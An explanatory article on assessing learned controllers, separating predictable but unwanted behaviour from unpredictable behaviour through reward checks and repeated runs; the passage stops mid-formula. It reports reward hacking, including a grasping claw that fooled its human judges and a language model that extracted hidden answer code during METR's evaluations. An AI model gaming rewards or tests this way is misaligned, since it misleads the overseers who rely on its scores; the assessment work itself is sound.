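# Telling predictable but undesirable behaviour from unpredictable behaviour in learned controllers

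## Two separate questions: is the behaviour wanted, and can it be anticipated?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Engineers use it to build controllers, systems that repeatedly read the state of something (a robot arm, a car, a board game) and choose an action that changes it. Such a controller can fail in two ways that people often confuse. It may consistently follow a strategy that nobody wants, or it may act in ways that its operators cannot anticipate. Either can occur without the other, so an assessor who mixes them up is likely to look for the fault in the wrong place.

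### How a controller learns and acts

The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an *observation* is the part of it that reaches the controller. OpenAI's introduction to the field, *Part 1*, warns that practitioners often write "state" where they mean "observation". A warehouse robot observes its camera image and its wheel speeds, but not the pallet around the corner. It then takes an *action*, such as a turn or a change of speed, and receives a *reward*, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number that indicates how well the robot is performing. Designers usually write the rule that produces this number. Training adjusts the controller to raise its expected total reward over a run, so anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward does not directly affect the result.

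Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and draws one according to those probabilities. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

Each action a controller takes changes the state that it observes next. A robot that turns into the wrong aisle sees that aisle next and has to choose its next action from there, whereas an image classifier that mislabels a photograph still receives the same next photograph. Forecasting the robot's tenth action therefore requires forecasting the nine before it and the world's response to each. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a general scheme in which the controller also has memory, an internal state that every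 new observation updates. The same camera image can therefore lead to different actions on different occasions, even under a deterministic policy.

Randomness can enter a trajectory at three points, and the formula that OpenAI gives for the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π has one factor for each:

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀. The brackets contain the probability that the world moves to the next state after action aₜ and the probability that the policy picks that action, and ∏ multiplies these over all the steps of the run. If the start is fixed and both the world and the policy are deterministic, a single trajectory has probability 1. Someone who knew every term and could calculate without error could then forecast the whole run, but operators almost never meet both conditions.

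### Four combinations

Behaviour is *undesirable* when it differs from what the designers or users intended, whatever reward it earns. It is *predictable* when a stated observer, with stated information, can forecast it at a stated level of detail. Neither definition depends on the other, and all four combinations occur.

| | The observer can forecast it | The observer cannot forecast it |
|---|---|---|
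| Wanted | A delivery robot takes the same clear route to its charging dock every night. | A chess program wins with moves that its opponent did not foresee. |
| Unwanted | A boat-racing agent circles to collect points and never finishes the race. | A self-driving car leaves its lane on some foggy bends and not on others, and nobody can find the pattern. |

Behaviour can be predictable and still be unwanted, although much writing on robots treats predictability as a virtue in itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI systems as a research field, measures unpredictability as the smallest average forecasting loss that any forecaster from an allowed family can reach. Because the constant forecast "it will fail" is never wrong for a system that always produces the worst outcome, that system scores zero on this measure, the same as one that always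 produces the best outcome.

*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) gives a neater example in a proof. A controller at a starting point can either stay there or take an action that moves it to the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it in place. At every step, the observer's best guess is that it will stay put. Suppose the controller is rewarded only for making the observer's guesses correct. Reaching the goal would make one guess wrong, at the moment of arrival, so the best policy is to stay at the start forever. Lepers and colleagues note that this problem disappears if designers combine this reward with a suitable second one, such as a small penalty for every step.

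Average performance does not show how predictable a system is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Predicting C and D requires both facts. E and F show no pattern that a simple formula can capture, if they have a pattern at all. An operator could make system A useful by keeping it off winding roads, but no such rule is available for system F.

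### What the word "predictable" leaves open

A tester cannot check a claim that a controller is predictable unless it states who makes the forecast, what information they have, how detailed the forecast is, and under which conditions it applies. A testable claim might be that a floor manager who sees a robot's position and current order can forecast which aisle it will enter next, on a dry floor, nineteen times in twenty.

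Whether behaviour can be anticipated can depend as much on the observer's information as on the controller. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested forecasts of an agent's next five actions, counting a forecast as correct only if all five were right. For agents that plan explicitly before they act, forecasts were significantly more accurate when the forecaster had access to the plans. The benefit of access to an agent's inner workings was less clear for agents without explicit plans. Even an observer who has all the relevant facts may lack the computing power to work out what follows from them. Lepers and colleagues cite earlier work on a social robot in which people's success at predicting the robot did not always match how predictable they thought it was. An assessor should therefore have operators write down forecasts and score them, rather than ask operators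 whether they feel they know the machine.

Whether behaviour counts as predictable can depend on the level of detail being predicted. In one of the grid worlds that Lepers and colleagues use, some cells are slippery, and a move from one of them has a 50% chance of carrying the agent two cells instead of one. An observer could predict every action correctly and still be wrong about the agent's position after about half of those moves.

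In the opposite case, an observer can predict the outcome but not the actions, as when a game program is stronger than the person watching it. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, argues that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves, and would then play as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but can still be quite sure who will win.

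Although the moves determine the outcome, even well-calibrated forecasts of Deep Blue's moves do not give a weaker player a forecast of the result, because the player lacks the computing power to trace what each possible move leads to. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. The player assigns a well-calibrated probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random from those probabilities. The player's forecasts of each move are then identical for the two programs, but the forecasts of the result are very different. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news for the player, because its search has probably found something the player missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

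The argument applies only to observers without machine aid, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* specifies; an engineer with a copy of the program can run it. It also fails in very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play. Most importantly for learned controllers, the argument relies on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew the criterion by which it chose its moves, so they had good reason to expect it to play for a win. An assessor of a learned controller knows the reward used in training but still has to find out what the policy actually pursues, and can be only as confident about the outcome as the evidence about that goal allows.

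When people claim that a controller's behaviour can be anticipated, the conditions are what they most often leave out. A forecast that holds on dry floors and familiar shelves may fail on wet floors, and a long record of correct forecasts in one setting does not by itself show that forecasts will be correct in another.

### Legible and explicable robots

Robotics researchers have divided the everyday idea of predictability further, because people who work beside a robot need to make more than one kind of prediction. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties that involve opposite inferences, one from motion to goal and the other from goal to motion. Motion is *legible* if a watcher can infer the goal from it quickly and confidently, and *predictable* if it matches what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect. For example,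 when a hand reaches for a green object with a red one beside it, a straight path is predictable, but the watcher cannot tell at first which object the hand is heading for. Swinging wide, away from the red object, makes the target clear early, but the path is less expected.

To quantify predictability, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects efficient motion. They assign each path a cost C, such as its length, and score its predictability as exp(−C), which falls exponentially as the cost rises. They then recruited 432 people online to test both properties on a simulated dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot named HERB. People in the predictability half of the study sketched the path they expected and rated how well the real one matched it. The efficient path matched better for the dot and the human,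 but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was too big to go straight, and another expected the robot to push against the neighbouring object as a prop. The study is small, and even the overall effect was modest (0.8 points on a seven-point scale). Still, the HERB result is a problem for safety documents that call behaviour "predictable to humans" without specifying which humans.

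Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, added a third term and refined the definitions of the other two. A plan is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. It is *predictable* if, once the robot has begun, few ways of finishing remain open, and *legible* if few possible goals remain open. A plan can easily have one of these properties without the others. If two routes to the goal are equally short, both are explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. If a robot begins with a strange detour that leaves only one way to finish, it is predictable from then on, although the plan as a whole makes no sense to the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa's definition of predictable is nearly the same as Chakraborti and colleagues' definition of explicable, so a reader who moves between the two literatures has to check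 the definition each time. For an assessor, who needs forecasts, the useful sense of predictable is that few ways of finishing remain.

All of this work depends on a model of the observer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats the observer as someone who has several hypotheses about the robot and does not know which is true. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) states that legible planning generally requires an explicit model of the observer as an agent that draws inferences from the robot's actions.

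None of the three properties implies that the behaviour is wanted. A robot can reach very legibly for the wrong object. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can match the observer's expectations even when the robot's goal is not the one the observer has in mind. A record of expected behaviour is therefore compatible with a goal that nobody intended, which should worry an assessor.

### Three sources of unpredictability

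A forecast can fail because of randomness, because of sensitivity to small differences, or because the observer does not know what the controller has learned.

Randomness can come from the policy or from the world. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, observe that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a controller no incentive to be predictable, and that many training methods encourage random actions so that the controller explores. Randomness limits how accurate a forecast can be, however much data the forecaster has. For example, if an event happens with probability 0.7 and a forecaster knows this exactly, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect) is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

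A controller can also be hard to predict even if it involves no randomness. If two almost identical starting states lead to trajectories that soon diverge, as with some chaotic walking controllers, any error in measuring the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. Better sensors only delay this. A test for randomness alone will miss this kind of unpredictability. For example, the measure that Jarne Ornia and colleagues use, which covers a finite set of states, is zero for every deterministic policy in a deterministic world.

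The remaining source of unpredictability is the observer's ignorance. The policy may be perfectly regular, but nobody has found the pattern yet. In this case, observing more runs does help, and so does inspecting the controller's plans, if it has any. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary results in which familiarity with a robot's way of moving helped people predict its motion, but with severe limitations, especially when the motion was less natural.

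A behaviour that surprises people at first can become predictable once they have seen it repeatedly. Designers may fail to foresee, before training, that their reward favours some odd strategy, but once the trained controller has followed it in ten runs out of ten, even an outsider who has seen those runs could forecast the eleventh. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes forecasts about systems that nobody has built or observed from forecasts about systems with a track record. It also lists reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend, among the phenomena that people failed to anticipate. This fairly describes what designers knew beforehand, but a controller that hacks its reward may be among the easiest to forecast once it has been observed.

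In an incident log, "unforeseen" means that the designers had not anticipated the behaviour at the time. Only further runs can show whether the controller will repeat it. Conversely, a designer may be confident before training that a policy will exploit some loophole, yet be unable to predict what the running policy will do in the next ten seconds.

### The order of the tests

Researchers have published methods relevant to each of these points, mostly in separate literatures. The methods are ordered below for assessing a single controller, but this order is not an established standard. The reward comes first because an assessor can examine it before the controller has run at all, and the most laborious search comes last.

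1. Check whether the reward pays for a strategy nobody wants. This can expose a bad incentive, sometimes before training. It cannot settle whether the controller will find the strategy.
2. Repeat the same situation many times. Error that is the same on every repeat (consistent error) suggests something the controller has learned, while error that differs from repeat to repeat (scattered error) suggests randomness or sensitivity.
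3. Measure how far ahead an observer can forecast the controller's path. The result is a time limit on forecasts, and it helps to tell randomness from sensitivity.
4. Change the conditions. A controller that behaved well in training may now pursue a wrong goal with full competence, or it may lose its competence and pursue nothing well. In familiar conditions the two can look alike.
5. Search for opponents and situations that make the controller fail. Ordinary runs may never meet them, and a controller whose failures looked scattered may turn out to fail every time a particular condition holds.

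## Checking whether the reward pays for a strategy nobody wants

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets beside the route but not for progress along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

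CoastRunners is the standard example of a *misspecified reward*, one that rewards something other than what its designers intended. In their post on it, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei complain that such behaviour breaks the engineering principle that systems should be "reliable and predictable". That seems only partly right, because although the loop surprised the designers, it was easy to predict once the boat had settled into it.

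### Why the loop wins

OpenAI's post gives no breakdown of the score, so the figures here are invented. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, the course has 20 targets, and crossing the finish line adds 500 points and ends the run. A good racer finishes in 90 seconds with 2,500 points. A boat that heads for the lagoon arrives after 10 seconds, having hit two targets on the way, then hits three more every 10 seconds.

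| Time limit (invented figures) | Racing to the finish | Circling in the lagoon | Circling, if targets never reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 2,500 | 2,600 | 500 |
| 120 seconds | 2,500 | 3,500 | 500 |
| 300 seconds | 2,500 | 8,900 | 500 |

The racer stops scoring at the finish line, while the circling boat keeps scoring until time runs out. Crashes don't reduce the score. A bigger prize for finishing only partly solves the problem, because the prize needed to beat the loop depends on the time limit. It would have to exceed 1,500 points under the 120-second limit and 6,900 under the 300-second limit.

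The last two columns have the same reward and differ only in whether the targets come back, which is a property of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, concludes that researchers cannot analyse a reward function apart from its environment. It also describes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of those units regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. In both games, the event that earns the reward can recur without progress towards the goal, and an assessor can check for this before training.

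### Stronger agents can change strategy abruptly

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined how the outcome depends on the learner's strength. They used four simulated tasks: controlling a few automated cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each task they defined a *true reward*, which stands for what the designers want, and trained agents on *proxy rewards* that differ from it, nine across the four tasks. A proxy could weight the right concerns wrongly, measure a concern by the wrong quantity, or cover only part of the system, as when a city measures speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

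Pan and colleagues then varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They also varied the length of training, how precisely the agent could set its actions, and the quality of its observations. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those, it fell suddenly, along with a change in the agents' behaviour.

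The clearest case is a highway with a slip road. The designers want short average journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the automated car into the traffic, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging brings all 20 cars to 27 metres per second, whereas stopping one car lets the other 19 travel at 30. Stopping it raises the average speed from 27 to 28.5, even though that car never finishes its journey.

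Not all five cases are this clear. In the diabetes task, the larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward there is the cost to a patient with little money. A richer patient might prefer the larger network's treatment. An assessor has to decide whose intention counts before calling a behaviour undesirable.

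The slip-road result matters most for forecasting. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have expected the car to merge. The larger networks' strategy is just as regular, but nothing in the smaller networks' behaviour suggested it. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends from weaker agents is not enough to ensure safety.

These cases suggest that an assessor should list what the reward omits, calculate how much reward bad strategies would earn, compare the reward with an independent measure of the result, and repeat these steps with a more capable agent.

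### Listing what the reward omits

Before looking at the reward, the assessor lists every outcome that the people affected care about. The assessor then marks which term of the reward measures each one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes a check for missing outcomes among its eight sanity checks for reward functions. Its list for a car covers progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the vehicle.

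A controller can push a quantity to an extreme when the reward omits it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot trained without a penalty on turning the waist, which Bora had removed because it came from a different robot's configuration. The waist joint then sat at its 45-degree limit on every step, with zero variance. His explanation is that if the rest of the reward depends even slightly on the joint's angle, and always in the same direction, the best angle is an extreme one, and only the joint's mechanical limit stops it. All the logged statistics looked better than those of the corrected controller, including average reward (27.4 against 25.7) and the share of cases in which the robot fell (2.8% against 5.3%). The study covers only one robot in simulation, but it shows that behaviour can be highly predictable and still unwanted.

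A reward term can also be too weak near its target. Bora's robot earned exp(−v²/σ²) for matching a commanded speed, where v is the error in speed and σ was 0.5 metres per second. This curve is nearly flat around zero error, so when the command is to stand still, drifting at 0.05 metres per second loses about 1% of the term, and drifting at 0.2 still earns 85%. If stepping forward makes balancing slightly easier, drifting earns more reward overall, and the robot did creep forward on every command to stand still.

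The list should also identify terms that reward a means rather than an end. Designers add these *shaping rewards* to guide the learner before it can reach the goal. Knox and colleagues found them in 13 of 19 publications on learned driving. One was a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. DeepMind (2020) also attributes the boat loop to a shaping reward that changed which strategy was best, although the boat's points came from the game's own score.

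### Calculating what bad strategies would earn

For each omission, the assessor describes a strategy that would exploit it: circle, stand still, park on the slip road, hold a joint at its limit. If a simulator is available, a few lines of hand-written code can usually carry the strategy out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends scripted policies of this kind for confirming a suspected simulator bug. The assessor then adds up the reward along the resulting trajectory τ:

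G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and arriving in sₜ₊₁. In Knox and colleagues' test, whenever people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the better one should have the higher G. If the scripted loop has a higher G than a proper race, we know the reward fails this test without having to train anything.

A bad strategy can spread even when it earns less than the intended one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which a robot arm had to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that scores camera images of the robot's attempt. Before training, successful attempts scored 0.64 on average and attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61, so the reward ranked them correctly. Training then raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of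 wrong-drawer openings by 10.9.

The reason is that most of the untrained arm's attempts achieved nothing and scored very low, which pulled the average over all attempts down to 0.32. Luo and colleagues analyse training that maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. When β is large, so that training is gentle, the share p(c) of attempts that end in outcome c changes at this rate:

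d log p(c) / d(1/β) = (average reward of outcome c) − (average reward of all attempts)

For successes this gives 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32, and for the wrong drawer 0.61 − 0.32 = 0.29. Both are positive and nearly equal, so both outcomes become more common and attempts that achieve nothing become rarer. The assessor should therefore compare a bad strategy with whatever it would replace.

What an unwanted strategy replaces depends on the task. In a second task, the arm had to stack one of two cubes and chose between them by position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one. In one arrangement, the wrong cube scored 0.67 and the right one 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted a problem there, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. They predicted no problem in two other arrangements, and wrong stacks disappeared in both.

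The check predicted the right direction in all nine studies, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. It needs between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained controller, against 5,040 for one training run. The evidence comes from only two tasks, both chosen by the people who proposed the check, but it includes results on a physical Franka arm. There, training against Robometer raised wrong-drawer openings from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, while the rate was 10.0% after training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

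### Comparing the reward with an independent measure

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the boat, the obvious metric is the share of races finished. Choosing a metric is often harder, because it can have the same weakness as the reward.

Dharna and colleagues describe a robotic claw trained on the judgements of people who watched video clips of it and decided whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A second group of judges watching the same camera would have made the same mistake, but a force sensor in the fingers would probably have detected that the claw was not holding the object.

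Averages can also hide failures. Bora's humanoid had to lift one leg, and training moved on to harder versions whenever the robot's average joint error stayed below 0.25 radians. The hip needed for the lift missed its target by about 1.03 radians, but only for about 30% of the motion. Because the average covered ten joints, the miss added only about 0.03 radians to it (1.03 × 0.3 ÷ 10). Training advanced at every check even though the robot kept both feet on the ground.

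Tracking the success rate would not have exposed the wrong-drawer problem, because successes rose as well. The usual accuracy test for a reward model, which measures how often it scores a random success above a random failure, would also have missed the problem. Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, which is barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer failures were a small share of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. The assessor needs a separate count for each bad outcome on the list.

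A reward can correlate well with the independent measure and still lead to bad behaviour when a controller is trained on it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Training moves the controller away from ordinary behaviour, and the relationship may then no longer hold. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking has occurred when optimising such a proxy produces less true reward than the base policy achieved. The assessor can therefore use the performance of the controller or human operators being replaced as a threshold. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards often stayed positively correlated across runs even after training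 had lowered the true reward. The assessor should therefore check the level of the independent measure as well as its correlation with the reward.

The assessor also has to decide how to score exploitation, and the result can depend almost entirely on that decision. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when estimating the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

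| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The model's attempts were the same in all three rows. An assessor of a controller should fix the scoring rule before seeing the results and publish the number of exploits next to the score.

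### Repeating the check with a more capable agent

A clean result applies only to the agent tested. The assessor should repeat the comparison before anyone deploys a larger network, trains the agent for longer or fits better sensors. Varying network size alone is not a sufficient test of capability. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues saw no drop in the true reward as networks grew, but longer training on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement did lower it, after an initial period in which both rewards rose.

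They also tried to automate the search for bad strategies. Their detectors compared the new network's choice of actions with that of a smaller network that people had already approved, in the same situations, and flagged large differences. Every detector did poorly on at least one of the five test problems, ranking a bad policy above an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors like these can support the independent measure but cannot replace it.

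Greater capability does not always lead to more exploitation of the reward. *SpecBench* (2026), which tested language models on long programming tasks, found that more capable models exploited the visible tests less, though they still did so. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models also exploited their rewards less, although the largest still had an exploitation rate of 11.9% under the better of two rewards. This is possibly because stronger models can more often do the task properly. Both studies tested language models rather than robot controllers, so they do not overturn the traffic result.

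The moment of change can also sometimes be forecast. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied language models learning to write code in an environment with known loopholes. They recorded how exploitation spread in ten training runs of a small model and used these records to predict when it would reach half of all attempts in a model about seven times larger. Their median error was 11.3%, smaller than the error from training the larger model five times and using those runs as the forecast. How often a model exploited the loophole before training was not enough to predict the timing, because the order of the tasks and the training settings also mattered. The method requires someone to have identified the loophole and built a detector for it, which nobody had done for the car on the slip road.

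### What the check misses

The calculation covers only the strategies that the assessor has thought of. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. Reading the reward function would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the simulator. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' check can score only outcomes that the untrained controller already produces occasionally, and training can create new ones.

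A loophole that yields high reward may also go unused, but trying random actions is a poor test of whether a controller will discover it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that could tamper with its own reward in a small region of space. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this loophole, but a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered it once the arm's assigned target happened to fall inside that region. An assessor who finds a high-reward loophole should therefore assume that a controller can learn to use it in training, unless the trained controller's own runs give good reason to think otherwise.

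Even when the reward is correct, a controller can learn to pursue something else that coincided with it during training (goal misgeneralisation). Inspecting the reward will not reveal this.

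## Repeating the same situation to separate consistent from scattered errors

Inspecting the reward can reveal what training encouraged, but the assessor has to run the controller to find out what it learned. The simplest experiment is to put it in the same situation many times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way. The assessor keeps the trained policy fixed, restores the same starting conditions before each run, and records how far the outcome is from the intended one. Statisticians call the consistent part of the error *bias* and the scattered part *variance*.

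### Splitting the error

Let xᵢ be the outcome of run i, t the intended outcome, and m the average outcome over all the runs. Then:

average of (xᵢ − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (xᵢ − m)²

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The equation is exact because deviations from an average sum to zero, which makes the cross terms cancel. If a robot stops 1 metre past a line on one run and 3 metres past it on another, the squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average stop is 2 metres past the line, so bias² is 4. Each run is 1 metre from that average, so the variance is 1.

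The *variance share* is the variance divided by the mean squared error, which gives the fraction of the error that is scattered. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Two invented controllers, both meant to stop on a line, show why the variance share is useful.

| | Average stop | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
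| Controller A | 2.0 m past the line | 0.1 m | 4.00 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 0.25% |
| Controller B | On the line | 2.0 m | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

A and B have the same mean squared error, but an operator who has watched A for a morning can forecast its next stop to within about 20 centimetres. The best forecast for B is "on the line", which will often be wrong by a metre or two. Which of them is more likely to hit a wall depends on where the wall is. The cause of A's error is present on every run and could be a badly calibrated sensor or something A learned. B's scatter could come from randomness or from sensitivity, and repeats alone are not enough to determine which.

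The result depends on what the assessor allows to vary. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) lists six sources of variation: the world's response to an action, the starting state, and noise in the policy's parameters, the reward signal, the sensors and the actuators. In a simulator with all six switched off, a deterministic policy has zero variance, however fragile it is. Outside a simulator, nobody can switch them all off, so it is worth logging the lighting, temperature and battery charge for every run.

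Too few repeats make scattered error look partly consistent. The average of n runs usually differs slightly from the true average, and this difference inflates the estimate of bias² by variance ÷ n on average. For controller B, ten runs would give an average estimated bias² of 0.4, although the true value is zero. Thirty runs would reduce this to 0.13.

The outcome should also be a distance or some other graded quantity. Suppose the assessor records only success (1) or failure (0), and the controller succeeds with probability p. Then bias² is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the variance share is p. The split therefore only restates the success rate and cannot show whether the failures resemble one another.

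In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested four kinds of learned policy on a small physical arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The policies learned by imitating a human operator, not from a reward, but the test works in the same way. He recorded how far each attempt got through four stages: starting to move, reaching the ball, carrying it and delivering it. One kind of policy, Diffusion Policy, failed in 107 of 110 attempts, and in 106 of those the arm never started. The human demonstrations had opened with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds. When Cowling cut out the pause and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. A success rate alone would not have shown that the error was consistent and apparently had one main cause in training.

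### Measuring how reproducible a policy is

Flageat and colleagues use the term *policy reproducibility* for a policy's ability to get similar results over many runs, and argue that evaluators should report it alongside average reward. In their example, two policies for a breakfast-cooking robot have the same average reward. The first makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the second makes a decent breakfast every day. Most people would probably prefer the second.

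To measure the spread, Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. (Their text sometimes calls it the "mean" absolute deviation, but the formula takes medians.) With Rᵢ as the total reward of run i:

MAD = median of |Rᵢ − median(R)|

Half the runs are closer to the median than this and half are further away. To compare policies, they subtract a multiple of the MAD from the average reward, which gives the *lower confidence bound*:

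LCB = average reward − α × MAD

The user chooses α according to how much reproducibility matters. If α is zero, only the average counts.

They prefer the MAD because a few extreme runs hardly affect it, but this is a serious weakness for a safety assessor. Suppose every superb breakfast earns the same reward. The median run is then a superb breakfast, and because 85% of runs earn exactly the median reward, the MAD is zero. The lower confidence bound would not penalise the burnt eggs at any value of α. The standard deviation would reflect them, so an assessor worried about rare failures should use that or count the failures directly.

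Flageat and colleagues tried their measures on two simulated walking robots, running each policy 256 times. With noisy actuators on the four-legged Ant, policies from two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, had MADs of 119 and 108 points. Evolution strategies, a method that improves a policy by trying random changes to its parameters, produced policies with a MAD of 0.87. This advantage mostly disappeared on the HalfCheetah robot, where the MADs were 210 for SAC, 139 for TD3 and 182 for evolution strategies.

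More reproducible policies tended to earn less. When only the Ant's starting state varied, SAC averaged about 7,270 points and evolution strategies about 5,310. Ranking them by lower confidence bound with α = 2,000 reversed the order, with about 3,650 for SAC and 4,630 for evolution strategies. But SAC's MAD in that test was only 1.7 points, so the reversal depends on a very large α. Anyone who uses this score has to justify α by how bad an unusual run would be.

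Two runs can also earn the same reward in different ways, which matters to people who work around the machine. Flageat and colleagues therefore describe each run by its behaviour, for example the proportion of time each foot touches the ground. They then calculate the distance between every pair of runs and take the MAD of those distances. The MAD measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are, so the median distance is worth reporting too.

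Controller A would do very well on all these measures of spread, although it never stops where it should.

### Repeating the training answers a different question

Repeating a situation with one trained policy helps an operator forecast what that machine will do next, while repeating the whole training run helps a developer forecast what the same recipe will produce. A number called the *seed* determines the many random choices made in training, such as the policy's initial parameters. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training system built on the robot simulator Gazebo, reports that five training runs with the same seed on a hovering task produced policies with identical parameters. With five different seeds, the final reward averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean. Every policy faced the same test episodes, without randomness, so all of this spread came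 from training.

Pooling the two kinds of repeat can give the wrong diagnosis. Suppose five training runs produce controllers that stop, on average, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 metres from the line, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The pooled average is on the line and the pooled variance is 2.01, so the variance share is 100% and the design looks like controller B. Yet each of the five stops in nearly the same place every time, and one of them is controller A. The variance has to be split again:

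total variance = variance between the policies' averages + average variance within a policy

Here that is 2.01 = 2.00 + 0.01. Almost all the scatter comes from training.

Reward totals can hide differences in behaviour between training runs. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) repeated training ten times with identical configurations on each of 18 simulated control tasks. The standard algorithms earned high rewards, but the resulting policies chose very different actions. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one policy started with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

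Their measure of behavioural consistency takes two independently trained policies, π⁽¹⁾ and π⁽²⁾, and averages the difference between their action probabilities over the states s that such policies visit:

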